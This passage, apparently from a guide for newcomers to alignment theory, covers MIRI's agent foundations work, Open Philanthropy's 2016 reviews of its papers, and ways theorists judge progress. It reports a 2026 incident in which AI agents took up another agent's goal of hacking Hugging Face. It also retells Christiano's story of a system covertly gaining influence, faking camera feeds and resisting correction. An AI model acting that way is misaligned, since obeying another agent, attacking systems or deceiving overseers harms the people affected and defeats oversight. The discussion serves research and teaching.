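| 1% | Bayesian that assumes 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helps a great deal when the Bayesian agent's assumption is badly wrong, makes no difference when the agent correctly assumes the world is risky, and hurts performance considerably when the world is safe. These figures are useful, but the comparison doesn't test the theory's main purpose, which is to help agents whose hypotheses leave out the true world. Here the Bayesian agent's hypotheses always included the true world, even when the agent gave it too little weight.

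Aryal and colleagues also tried a version of Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 as the prize. If the predictor is right with probability $\alpha$, taking one box earns $10\alpha$ on average, while taking both earns $10(1-\alpha) + 1$. One box is better when $\alpha$ is above 0.55, and the agent switched at that point. But the researchers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. They write that it chose correctly "for the correct reason", unlike an agent that follows evidential decision theory. The two agents would earn the same, so the experiment can't show which agent's reason is correct.

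An earlier result about Newcomb's problem applies to ordinary learning algorithms. In 2021 James Bell and colleagues studied agents that learn how much each action pays, in worlds that respond to the agent's overall policy. Suppose an agent takes one box 99 per cent of the time, and a perfect predictor knows this. The closed box is nearly always full, so when the agent occasionally takes both boxes, it usually gets $11 instead of $10. It therefore learns to take both more often. The predictor then leaves the closed box empty more often, and the agent ends up with about $1 a round.

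Bell and colleagues proved that such agents can settle only on policies that still look best once the predictor has responded to them, and may never settle on the best policy. A beginner can reproduce the example in a few lines of code. The example also shows that theoretical work on decision-making can lead to definite predictions about software people already use.

### Why experiments had a small role

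Most of these experiments came from outside MIRI or after its main period of research. MIRI's researchers did not run more of them because they were studying ideal reasoners, often with unlimited computing power, which left nothing to run. When a reviewer complained in 2016 that an algorithm for logical uncertainty would take exponential time, Soares replied that "we're not looking for practical algorithms". The existing theories of ideal learning could not run on any computer and still did not explain how to reason about unproved mathematics, so an algorithm that a computer could run in principle was progress, however slow.

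Soares also argued that practical shortcuts inherit the faults of the methods they approximate. If the ideal version of a method breaks down when it reasons about itself, a faster version probably will too, and a benchmark might not reveal it. This is a good reason to study the ideal case but a weaker reason not to study practical systems, because an approximation may also have faults that the ideal version lacks.

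In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Altair gives a more personal reason for not running experiments. Physicists run experiments because there are observations nobody can explain. Altair was trying to clarify what a dangerous kind of future system would be, and in 2023 he did not believe experiments would help. Running them anyway "would not be an honest activity", he writes, because he would only be doing it to look scientific. He was also unsure what counts as an experiment, and asked whether proving something about how a Turing machine behaves would qualify.

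One can reply that a theory of agency ought to apply to the agents that already exist. A reviewer for Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether "a fixed system is behaving reasonably", rather than what an algorithm does in the limit. The reviewer's example was Q-learning, a common method of training agents, which tends to overestimate how good the agent's situation is. Researchers understood why this happens, designed a corrected version and found that it worked better in practice. Soares agreed that such research was worthwhile but thought the machine learning community would do it without MIRI's help.

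Altair accepts part of the reply. He thinks theories in the field could make predictions. One of his research questions is how to tell whether a machine learning system contains an optimiser, and an answer could help people evaluate real systems for safety. Levine similarly wants definitions of "goal" and "belief" that researchers can use to measure what an AI system is pursuing.

Such definitions would clearly have been useful in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. The goal came from another AI agent, not from a person. Investigators read transcripts of the agents' reasoning and learned how the agents had planned the attack, but newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. To find those models' goals, researchers would need to know what to look for inside them.

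## What expert reviewers could tell about the work

MIRI ran few experiments, so outsiders who wanted to judge its research had to read the papers or ask someone who could. Open Philanthropy did both on an unusual scale in 2016, when it was deciding how much money to give MIRI, because MIRI's work often fell outside every academic subfield and few people clearly had the background to assess it. Its evaluation is the fullest record of informed outsiders trying to judge agent foundations.

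### Five results and twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, because the money would pay for more new staff. Older work might also have involved Paul Christiano, one of the evaluators.

Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty: *Inductive Coherence*, Kosoy's unfinished draft *Optimal Predictors*, the still unpublished result on logical induction, and *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*. The last is about learning how often claims of a given kind are true when the answers arrive later and later. The fifth paper, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, describes software that reasons about its own proofs.

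Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were the external reviewers. Logical induction got no external review because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. MIRI did present it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and how it might make AI safer. Finally, Dewey, two colleagues and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

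### "Technically nontrivial, but unimpressive"

Open Philanthropy's advisors compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision, and thought a supervised student would produce substantially more.

Most of the advisors did not think solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing AI risk, though some thought it could help. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the most capable systems are built with deep learning, so the advisors were at least considering the relevant scenario.

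The reviews are more varied than the summary. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, five of them from external reviewers.

The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar did best. It considers a program that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must check its own successor in the same way, and so on. Gödel showed that a strong logical system cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so a program cannot simply trust proofs made in its own logic. Fallenstein and Kumar let each version rely on a slightly stronger assumption than the next one needs, so a program that starts with enough of these assumptions can approve any chosen number of successors. They built this into HOL, a system for computer-checked proofs.

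The external reviewer called the paper exceptionally well written and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. The reviewer added that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program. One of the advisors considered the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research", because they expected future AI systems to rely mainly on rules of thumb rather than proofs.

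*Asymptotic Convergence* did worst, and its two external reviewers disagreed about basic facts. One thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two, while the other thought an expert would need a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The first reviewer knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The second listed earlier papers on delayed answers and said at least two already covered the unbounded case.

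The second reviewer also found gaps in the proof of a lemma on which the main theorem depends. The reviewer concluded that nobody could yet be sure the theorem was true, though it could probably be repaired. In his published replies, Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, a co-author, then posted clarifications that supplied the missing steps.

The same reviewer asked why the paper did not use a standard method that keeps a running score for each forecaster and relies on the high scorers. Soares replied that the paper contains a counterexample. In it, each toss of a fair coin settles the answers to a whole run of questions, and the runs get longer and longer. A forecaster who always says "heads" will sometimes be right about a whole run because of one lucky toss, and the standard method counts this as thousands of successes. A newcomer could check this argument without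 knowing anything about AI.

The reviewers of *Inductive Coherence* mostly questioned its purpose. One saw no reason to think its conditions were the right ones for a reasoner with limited time. This reviewer had looked at a few other MIRI papers and thought the researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", adding that readers should take this with "a huge grain of salt". One of the advisors listed ways the paper might still matter for safety. The first, which the advisor considered very possible, was "I haven't understood this result and have misjudged it".

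Soares accepted much of the criticism. One reviewer wrote that *Asymptotic Convergence* added very little to existing knowledge, and Soares agreed with "pretty much all of" that review. But he thought the reviewers had focused on the wrong thing. MIRI was interested in the mismatch between the two papers' methods, each of which suited one kind of reasoning, and no external reviewer had been asked about that. The advisor who feared having misjudged *Inductive Coherence* did notice the mismatch, and wrote that it might lead to something more exciting.

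### What Soares predicted

Before sending the papers out, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the reviews. Soares gave these chances that external reviewers would consider each paper good, "meh" or bad:

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither external reviewer was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both were negative, and one found gaps in the proof |
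| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews, which Open Philanthropy did not publish |
| Fallenstein and Kumar's paper | 10% | 65% | 25% | The only external reviewer was impressed |

He correctly predicted a mostly cool reception and foresaw some of the complaints in detail, including the one about ignoring standard methods. But he had said he would be quite surprised if reviewers found serious technical flaws.

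He also gave Fallenstein and Kumar's paper only a 10 per cent chance of the reception it got. This is weaker evidence against him than it looks. If the four forecasts are independent, the chance that at least one paper would do well is:

$$1 - (0.80 \times 0.92 \times 0.75 \times 0.90) \approx 0.50$$

So there was about an even chance of one pleasant surprise. His figure was low because he thought most reviewers would not understand the result and some would say Gödel had proved it impossible. The actual reviewer understood it very well and explained how it avoids Gödel's theorems. The paper had already appeared at a conference on theorem proving, a field where researchers had long worked on related questions, so Open Philanthropy could find someone who knew the subject, though with difficulty. The papers on logical uncertainty had no such community, so their reviewers came from neighbouring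 subjects and judged them by what matters in those subjects.

MIRI had also suggested its paper that solves the grain of truth problem using reflective oracles. Soares gave the paper a better than 40 per cent chance of a good reception, but Open Philanthropy did not include it.

### Yudkowsky on results that look easy

Several reviewers treated difficulty as a sign of quality. Open Philanthropy had encouraged this by asking on its review form how long a graduate student would need to get similar results. Yudkowsky had argued before the reviews that difficulty was the wrong thing to measure. In an email that Soares published with his own replies, Yudkowsky wrote that the techniques people eventually use in safe AI systems will probably have "very simple cores". Such a core might take up three paragraphs, and a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could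 have thought of that." When one of MIRI's solutions looked hard, he took this as a sign that its researchers were still confused.

Yudkowsky gave the example of Armstrong's first proposal for an agent that does not mind being switched off. He thought this simple proposal "completely failed to work", but still counted it as a lot of progress, because anyone who has seen it knows that there is a problem to solve and that one obvious solution fails. He expected most of the benefit to come from stating problems clearly enough for people to see that they are open. He compared this with causal models, whose central idea is simple even though Judea Pearl had many complicated things to prove about it.

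If Yudkowsky is right, a newcomer should not take a long, difficult proof as evidence of progress on alignment. The praise for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, which rested partly on how few people could have written it, would also be weak evidence of its value. But a result can look easy either because somebody has finally found the right concept or because the result is trivial, and a reviewer's remark that a student could have done it in two days doesn't show which. Soares later told a critic that MIRI's proof for *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the hard part was noticing the two kinds of reasoning and seeing that the simple methods for them conflict.

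A better test is what people can do with the idea afterwards. The logical induction criterion, for example, is short, but it implies many of the properties that researchers had wanted separately. But such consequences can take years to appear, and a reviewer reads the paper before then.

### How much can a few reviews establish?

Each published paper had only one or two external reviewers, so chance played a large part. If a third of qualified experts would admire a paper and a funder picks two experts at random, the probability that neither admires it is $(2/3)^2$, or 44 per cent. The two estimates for *Asymptotic Convergence*, a day or two and a couple of weeks, also show how much depended on who was asked. Open Philanthropy did not publish reviews of other groups' safety research on the same form. Such reviews would have shown whether its reviewers were just as hard to impress elsewhere.

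A further problem would have remained with a hundred reviewers. MIRI had warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time to talk to its researchers. Open Philanthropy reported this warning and said that it saw no compelling alternative. The warning matters because of how evidence works:

$$\frac{P(\text{valuable} \mid \text{review})}{P(\text{slight} \mid \text{review})} = \frac{P(\text{valuable})}{P(\text{slight})} \times \frac{P(\text{review} \mid \text{valuable})}{P(\text{review} \mid \text{slight})}$$

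The left side gives the odds, after a review, that the work is valuable rather than slight. The last fraction is the probability of such a review if the work is valuable, divided by its probability if the work is slight. If we take Soares's 8 per cent as the chance that valuable work of this kind gets a good review, and assume that slight work gets one 2 per cent of the time, the fraction for a review that isn't good is 92/98. Someone who thought the work 50 per cent likely to be valuable should then drop only to about 48 per cent. After a good review, the fraction is 4, and the same person should rise to 80 per cent.

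On these figures, a good review is strong evidence that the work is valuable, while a bad one is almost no evidence that it isn't. But the 8 per cent figure came from the head of the organisation under review. If experts usually recognise valuable work, the bad reviews count heavily against MIRI. A funder has to judge how often experts recognise valuable work before interpreting the reviews, and needs evidence other than the reviews to do so.

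Talking to researchers at length did not settle it either. Dewey knew the field and had worked with MIRI before. Partway through his 100 hours, he wrote down what he had understood, and the document revealed many misunderstandings. Soares blamed himself for assuming that he had been clear. Dewey was still unconvinced at the end and explained his doubts in an essay the following year.

Soares came to think his main disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisors was about two points outside the papers. He expected it to be very hard to align a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and he thought basic research could change which kind of AI people build first. The advisors were more doubtful about both. Someone's opinion on these points could largely determine how relevant they found any theorem about logical uncertainty, however good the proof.

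### The $500,000 grant

Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. Mainly because of its doubts about the research, it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal. It thought one could argue for any amount from nothing to $1.5 million a year.

Several of Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving MIRI any money had little to do with the papers. MIRI had described the alignment problem in detail as early as 2001, when few others were paying attention, and its staff had spent a great deal of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict. Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, and Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem better. But he had also collaborated with MIRI,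 so he may instead have shared more of its assumptions.

In its announcement, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and most of the criticisms reasonable. But it pointed out that the two papers on logical uncertainty had led directly to logical induction, so it was more confident than the reviewers that these papers were steps in the right direction. It suggested that the reviewers might have missed this because MIRI had explained the work badly, or because nobody could have judged its importance from the papers alone.

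### One enthusiastic reviewer

Open Philanthropy had expected to reassess MIRI in depth after two years and to look for a stronger case that was easier to evaluate. It changed its mind sooner, and in October 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The grant came to $1.25 million a year, half of what MIRI conservatively expected to be able to spend well. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017), the increase depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

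The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy described the reviewer as a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and whom at least one of its close advisors and the wider field considered outstanding. It had not previously found anyone like this who was similarly excited about MIRI's technical work. It also worried less about seeming to endorse MIRI, because it had by then made several other AI safety grants.

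The calculation above shows why one good review might outweigh a dozen others. If admirers are rare even for valuable work, finding one is strong evidence that the work is valuable. The evidence is somewhat weaker if the funder has asked many people. With a dozen reviewers and the same figures, the chance of at least one good review is 63 per cent for valuable work and 22 per cent for slight work, so finding an admirer multiplies the odds that the work is valuable by about 3 instead of 4. The new review also concerned a much stronger result than those in the two papers that had done badly the year before.

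The balance of its advisors' opinions still left Open Philanthropy sceptical, and it would not normally make such a large grant because of one review. However, it now had a "much more robust" case for thinking that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a very large benefit, but a newcomer with only one career may want better odds.

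The review that helped bring in $3.75 million remains private. When a reader asked about it, Open Philanthropy replied that it did not have permission to share the reviewer's identity or reasoning. The nine reviews that are public contain little praise for most of the work.

Later grants, despite their size, are even weaker evidence of whether the research was going well. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. Both times, it saw the basic pros and cons much as before and set the amount by combining the judgments of a committee. Neither write-up mentions a new technical review, and by then MIRI was keeping most of its new results private.

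### Bad explanations or slight results?

MIRI's donors argued about what the 2016 reviews meant. In *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) called the comparison with an unsupervised student "bemusingly unfair". He knew mathematics doctoral students at Oxford and found it plausible that the papers matched the output of some of the most talented. He also thought that stating a problem in technical terms is often the hard part, and that the solution may then be easy. One of the reviewers objected that they had cared about this, pointing to passages questioning whether MIRI's definitions suit their intended problems, and Cotton-Barratt conceded the point.

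His view of MIRI's explanations is more useful because it includes evidence both for and against them. He had talked to its researchers for about three years without always following them, and he counted this against them because natural, correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. But he had also seen them repeatedly fail to explain something and then succeed more than a year later. For example, he had once thought decision theory was irrelevant to AI safety, but had come to see how it might matter.

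Another participant had attended a MIRI workshop and promised to write up one of its ideas. This person could explain the idea at a party but got "completely lost" trying to write it down, and suspected that much of what MIRI knew was similar folklore. A member of MIRI's board replied to Cotton-Barratt that this is normal at an early stage. In her account, research begins as something one person can't put into words, then becomes an intuition that a few colleagues share. Later, many people read it but disagree about its value, and finally everyone in the field recognises it. She thought that nothing in AI safety had reached the last stage. She added that much of this research disappears along the way because it was a mirage, so an idea that is hard to explain isn't necessarily deep.

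One critic rejected the idea that MIRI had been misunderstood. The critic found it hard to imagine a fairer review, since two of the evaluators had worked with MIRI, one had studied its agenda for 100 hours, and outside experts had read its papers. If these people could not see the value of the work, the critic thought it more likely that MIRI was on the wrong track or doing little good research. The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable. The critic lost, and the money went to MIRI.

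The bet was about Open Philanthropy's opinion, so losing it doesn't show that the critic was wrong about the research. Logical induction does show that the first reviewers underrated two modest papers as steps towards something better. The explanation that MIRI had good work and described it badly therefore holds up fairly well for mathematical quality, but much less well for the claim that the work would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy's advisors remained sceptical of that claim on balance even after the enthusiastic review, and in three of his 2016 replies Soares put off a fuller explanation to future blog posts.

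### What could a newcomer learn from such reviews?

The most useful comments were the most specific ones. Any author would want to know about a gap in a lemma, earlier papers that cover part of the result, or a missing example. One reviewer wanted to see a natural case in which *Inductive Coherence* gives sensible probabilities and older methods don't. Soares agreed that the lack of such a case was a weakness. A newcomer can ask a specialist with no opinion about AI risk for comments like these, and act on them within weeks.

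Estimates of difficulty are less helpful, since they varied widely and may measure the wrong thing. Comments about relevance depend largely on what the reviewer expects AI to be like. A newcomer can learn from them which assumptions the work needs, but equally competent reviewers may disagree about whether those assumptions are true.

Before they start, newcomers can ask themselves some of Open Philanthropy's questions. Who else is working on this? Which obstacle to safe AI would it help to remove, and is the obstacle real? When would the work turn out to be irrelevant? If newcomers find these questions hard to answer, reviewers will probably find them harder. Several reviewers struggled to say why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty, and one advisor had to guess.

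Few newcomers could get an evaluation like this one, which took a dozen reviewers and months of work. MIRI spent several times as much effort on it as charities normally spend on a grant application. A newcomer would ordinarily submit a paper to a conference instead. Soares expected the external reviews to resemble those MIRI had already received from a conference, in which reviewers accepted the mathematics but couldn't see what it was for. Fallenstein and Kumar's experience suggests that authors get better-informed reviews when they choose a question that an established field already studies. MIRI deliberately looked for problems that suited no existing field, which Soares called "low-hanging fruit on strange branches".

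Alignment researchers have since tried to build their own review system. The *Proceedings of ILIAD* (2025), a conference journal meant to connect the AI Alignment Forum with academia, published nine workshop papers in its first issue. Its organisers pay reviewers and have them write the abstracts. *An Alignment Journal* describes a larger project with similar features. For each accepted paper, a reviewer will publish a short assessment of its strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work. According to *The Alignment Journal*, eight senior editors with different specialities will run the journal at launch. Authors there should at least find reviewers who already know why someone might care about the problem. Those reviewers may also share the field's assumptions, which the professors in 2016 did not.

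## Judging progress without experiments

Work in agent foundations may take years to write up, and reviewers can't judge it until then, so theorists have to judge their own progress in the meantime. Alex Altair explained how he does this in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, about a year after he began working alone. He estimated that his level in mathematics was roughly that of a graduate student halfway through the first term, so his account gives a fair picture of what a newcomer without a mentor can do.

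### Altair's routine

Altair begins with a concept that confuses him, such as optimisation, and looks for a mathematical definition that captures what people mean by it. He tests the definition on a list of examples. He then looks for theorems that follow from it and apply to the real world, "even if through a long chain of approximations". He also explains his ideas to other people, because this exposes gaps in his understanding. If he could never persuade anyone, he would suspect he was wrong, even if he no longer felt confused.

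Proving theorems is the safest of these checks for a beginner, since each step of a proof is either valid or not, and software can check many proofs. Explaining an idea to a friend is less reliable, because a patient friend will notice a missing step but probably won't know that somebody tried the same idea in 2015 and found that it failed. Altair posted his agenda partly to invite criticism, and he received some from strangers.

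He also logs his time. He divides his work into original problems, keeping up with the field, learning mathematics, talking to other researchers and writing up results, and he regularly reviews the balance. He would naturally plan to learn all of mathematics first, but he expects he would never get past that step, so he studies a new branch only after noticing several times that it would have helped him. These habits stop a solitary researcher from drifting, but he can't use them to tell whether his ideas are any good.

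His timetable has the same weakness. After a year he had learned a great deal but produced no notable results, which he considered normal for someone starting a doctorate. He hoped to have a substantial body of results, even if negative, by the end of the sixth year. But he would expect a first year without notable results whether or not his approach works, so the lack of results is almost no evidence either way.

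### Trying a definition of optimisation on the examples

The list of examples can give an answer in an afternoon. Altair describes optimisation as a system's state getting "steered into a smaller region of the state space", where the state space is the set of all conditions the system could be in. He offers this as an intuition that still needs a formal definition. An obvious first attempt drops the word "steered" and just measures how much the region shrinks. Let $A$ be the set of states in which the system might start, and $A_t$ the set of states in which it might be after a time $t$. The amount of optimisation, in bits, is then:

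$$\log_2 \frac{|A|}{|A_t|}$$

The bars stand for the size of a set. Suppose a program looks for the lowest point on a curve. It may start from any of 1,024 guesses, and it always ends at the same answer. Its score is $\log_2 1{,}024$, or 10 bits. This is how the definition handles the nine examples on Altair's list:

| Example | Does it count as optimisation? | What the answer reveals |
|---|---|---|
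| Numerical optimisation, such as the program above | Yes | The definition works as intended |
| A ball rolling downhill | Yes, if many starting points lead to one resting place | Few people would call the ball an optimiser |
| A bottle cap that keeps water in | No, because the water starts in the bottle and stays there | The answer changes if one compares it with a bottle that has no cap |
| An ideal gas at equilibrium | No, because its pressure is already even | A gas on its way to equilibrium does count |
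| Biological evolution | Yes for a population adapting to cold | It is unclear for life as a whole, which has spread into millions of forms |
| Humans | Yes, for whatever they reliably achieve | The score ignores how they achieve it |
| AI systems | Yes, for the same reason | It ignores the method here too |
| An oracle AI, which only answers questions | It depends | Someone must decide whether the people who act on the answers are part of the system |
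| The entire universe | No, in classical physics | The score is zero even though the universe contains all the other examples |

If the ball can start from any of about a million points in a valley and always comes to rest at the bottom, it scores 20 bits, twice as much as the search program. The formula therefore can't be measuring what makes a powerful AI system dangerous.

A deeper difficulty is that the definition works only after someone decides which features of the world to count, and it doesn't specify how to decide. Liouville's theorem implies that in a closed system governed by classical mechanics, the region of possible exact states keeps the same volume forever. When the ball comes to rest, friction has warmed the ground, and the motion of the molecules there still depends on where the ball started. If we count every molecule, the region has not shrunk.

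Putting "steered" back in might help. Requiring the system to reach its target even after a disturbance would not rule out a ball, which rolls back down when nudged uphill. A wall across the slope is a better test, because it stops the ball but a person walks round it. This suggests requiring the system to succeed in many different worlds. Altair suspects that any process that meets this requirement must build a model of its world and use it to choose its actions, and one of his research questions is how to prove this. A beginner who works through these examples has turned a vague idea into one that might become a theorem.

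The examples can't settle which answers are right. Someone willing to call a bottle cap a very weak optimiser will keep a definition that someone else rejects. One of Altair's readers objected that even a rock counts as an optimiser on some accounts. The reader also pointed out that people can describe a language model as optimising in several ways, and that little of use seems to follow. A definition could therefore handle all nine examples and still be useless. A beginner working alone also has no one to object if they drop an awkward example from the list.

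### Looking for a story of failure

Paul Christiano's method, which the contest on eliciting latent knowledge later used, lets researchers judge ideas more quickly. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system safely and trying to tell a plausible story in which the system ends up deceiving people and resisting correction. If he finds such a story, he changes or replaces the training method. As in the contest, the story doesn't have to be likely, only consistent with everything he knows about the world.

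His first example is a system that predicts what its cameras will show after each possible plan. People watch the predicted videos and score them, and the system picks a plan that should score well. In the failure story, the system finds a plan that gains influence in ways no person would notice, then uses that influence to tamper with the cameras, producing fake videos that look better than any real future could.

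AI assistants would help by pointing out consequences the people have missed, but the system may know about events that no camera shows, such as what code a distant computer is running. It may have learned this through a process too complicated to break into pieces for the assistants. The assistants then could not warn the people that the plan depends on that computer hacking the cameras.

The next method searches for a model of the world that people can understand. Christiano imagined a system that simulates every atom and reads its predictions off the simulation. Adding facts about people or computers would make such a model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave those facts out. He then noticed that this story of failure was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. For much the same reason, Solomonoff's learner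 fails to model a world that contains the learner. But the story became possible again when he replaced the atoms with a coarser model that was still unfamiliar to people.

This method is fast because one good story is enough to reject a proposal, and nobody has to find out first how real neural networks behave. It is much weaker at approving proposals. Suppose that 90 per cent of proposals have a fatal flaw, and that an expert who looks for a flaw finds it nine times in ten, while a beginner finds it three times in ten. If the expert finds nothing, the chance that the proposal is flawed falls to 47 per cent:

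$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1} \approx 0.47$$

If the beginner finds nothing, it falls only to 86 per cent. Beginners can trust a flaw they have found and checked much more than their failure to find one.

The method produces objections, but the researcher still has to decide when to give up on an approach, and people can disagree about whether a story is good enough to justify that. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked Christiano how he decides that a story is convincing enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Shah recalled that people had raised an early version of the objection about AI assistants years before Christiano moved on. Christiano answered that he considers a story plausible until someone shows that it isn't. He added that he had probably always been able to imagine how the approach might fail, but until mid-2017 he thought something like it might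 work without many big changes.

Christiano admits that his problem is far less precise than problems in ordinary computer science, where a theorist can write down the exact network on which an algorithm runs slowly. He cites early cryptography as a precedent. Before the field had exact definitions of security, researchers told stories about how an eavesdropper might learn something about a secret.

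*Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025) recommends the same exercise to newcomers. Its author, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, suggests finding the flaws in five proposals, then inventing one or two and finding the flaws in those. He thinks beginners should mostly practise on complete plans for a safe and useful AI, because someone who studies only one component may not notice that the plan has just moved the hard part to another. When a proposal fails, he advises guessing a general rule, such as "no proposal can work unless it does X", then arguing against it.

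### What a proof confirms

These checks differ in how much they leave to opinion. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed this in a 2025 essay on which parts of alignment research people could safely hand over to AI systems. Work is much easier to automate if people can tell good results from bad ones. He thinks they are fairly good at this when they can run experiments or check a formal proof. What he calls conceptual research relies mainly on thinking and argument, and nobody gets to see the answer afterwards. His typical examples are philosophy and forecasting the distant future, where disagreements last much longer than in the experimental sciences.

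Carlsmith counts work on the nature of agency as conceptual, along with attempts to formalise concepts that matter for alignment. The field has many theorems, but a theorem about optimisation usually rests on a definition of optimisation, which people choose by argument. For example, Liouville's theorem shows that the formula above gives the universe a score of zero, but it doesn't show whether shrinking regions are the right thing to measure.

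In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025), Altair makes the related point that agent foundations researchers mostly work as mathematicians do but want their results to be about something real. Mathematicians may study axioms that correspond to nothing in the world, while scientists validate a theory by predicting observations.

Work can also move from one of Carlsmith's categories to another. Researchers could only argue about deceptive AI systems until there were models capable enough for experiments on deception. Such a move will not help if experiments become possible only after people have had to rely on the theory.

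AI models are another source of criticism for someone without a mentor. In 2025, Carlsmith already found them useful for thinking through conceptual questions and judged them better at philosophy than most bright undergraduates. He also warns that a model's answers may appeal to flaws in a person's view. A beginner can protect against this by asking for a counterexample, which anyone can check, rather than asking whether an idea is promising.

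### Should theorists want faster feedback?

Altair expected to wait years for results, and one reader asked whether researchers could do better. Another reader replied that pressure for quick results would make projects short-sighted. This second reader argued that good research depends on taste, a sense of which questions matter, and that a researcher with unusual taste can't expect other people to confirm it. If an idea were easy to explain, someone would probably have had it already. The first reader answered that people can train their taste if they work at it, and that alignment researchers have too little time not to try, though the reader was asking only that they make some attempt.

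John Wentworth argues against easy feedback more forcefully in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). He compares most alignment researchers to a drunk man who drops his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for policy work. Bob spends the same months on having AI systems debate each other. He produces small but visible results, so he keeps going and his funders keep paying.

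To see how strong this effect could be, suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. Each year, 80 per cent of those on the hard problem leave, compared with 20 per cent of those on the easy one. After two years, 2 people remain on the hard problem and 32 on the easy one. The easy problem now has 94 per cent of the researchers, although nobody has argued that it matters more. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems could still be the right ones under this model. He thinks they aren't, but refers readers to other posts for his reasons.

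He also describes a third newcomer, Carol, who glimpses the hard part of a problem, sees nowhere to start, and turns to something easier without quite noticing. He proposes to solve this by recruiting people with about the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, who in his experience do see places to start.

Commenters on Wentworth's post challenged several of these claims. One argued that most theorists must be wrong about which problems are the hard ones, because they disagree with each other. This critic added that someone who ignores a lack of visible progress may spend years on a doomed approach or an irrelevant problem, and guessed that such stubbornness had done as much damage as looking under streetlights. Another called theoretical agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" and said that alignment research became grounded only when people began experimenting with real models. One commenter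 complained that researchers have no concrete feedback about which strategies could align systems at least as intelligent as people. Another replied that they have plenty, because people can tell whether an idea makes sense by thinking hard about it.

The commenters also included Wentworth's ideal recruit, a physics doctoral student who had read LessWrong for years and asked how to find out whether they had anything to contribute. One person advised thinking the subject through from scratch and studying the existing field as if its members were aliens. Others recommended MATS, a mentoring programme, but Benson-Tilsen worried that it would push the student towards streetlight research. The student had no obvious way to choose between these confident, contradictory answers.

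### Can theory go wrong without anyone noticing?

The most detailed argument for checking theory against experiments came from an anonymous critic in the discussion of Altair's 2025 post. The critic argued that for every mathematical model that captures something important about the world, a huge number look similar but don't, and that elegance can't be used to tell them apart. The critic also said that people remember the pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, and quoted Conor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, as saying that people are "really, really bad" at long abstract arguments unless they keep checking them against the world.

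The critic also rejected Altair's claim that he can't experiment on powerful agents because none exist yet. Humans are fairly intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, and so do current AI models, which are inexpensive to test. A theory of agency ought to explain how they resemble its ideal agent and how they differ from it. If it can't explain either, the critic saw little reason to trust it about future machines. This is probably the strongest point against Altair's approach, because he could start such tests now, and several of his own examples already exist.

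The LessWrong user aysja replied that many basic concepts in science came from philosophical or mathematical thinking, citing Einstein's thought experiments and Turing machines among other examples. Aysja added that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few very valuable successes can justify a method that usually fails. The critic answered that those theories survived because scientists later tested them. Both accept that the theory must eventually be tested against reality, but they still disagree about how long a theorist can safely work before then.

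### Progress as a number

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (2025), Sam Marks of Anthropic proposed a numerical measure of progress in alignment auditing, the examination of AI models for hidden goals and bad behaviour. Researchers can train a model with a planted problem and ask an automated auditor, itself an AI system, to find it. Marks suggests that researchers should build tools that help such auditors succeed more often on a standard set of models.

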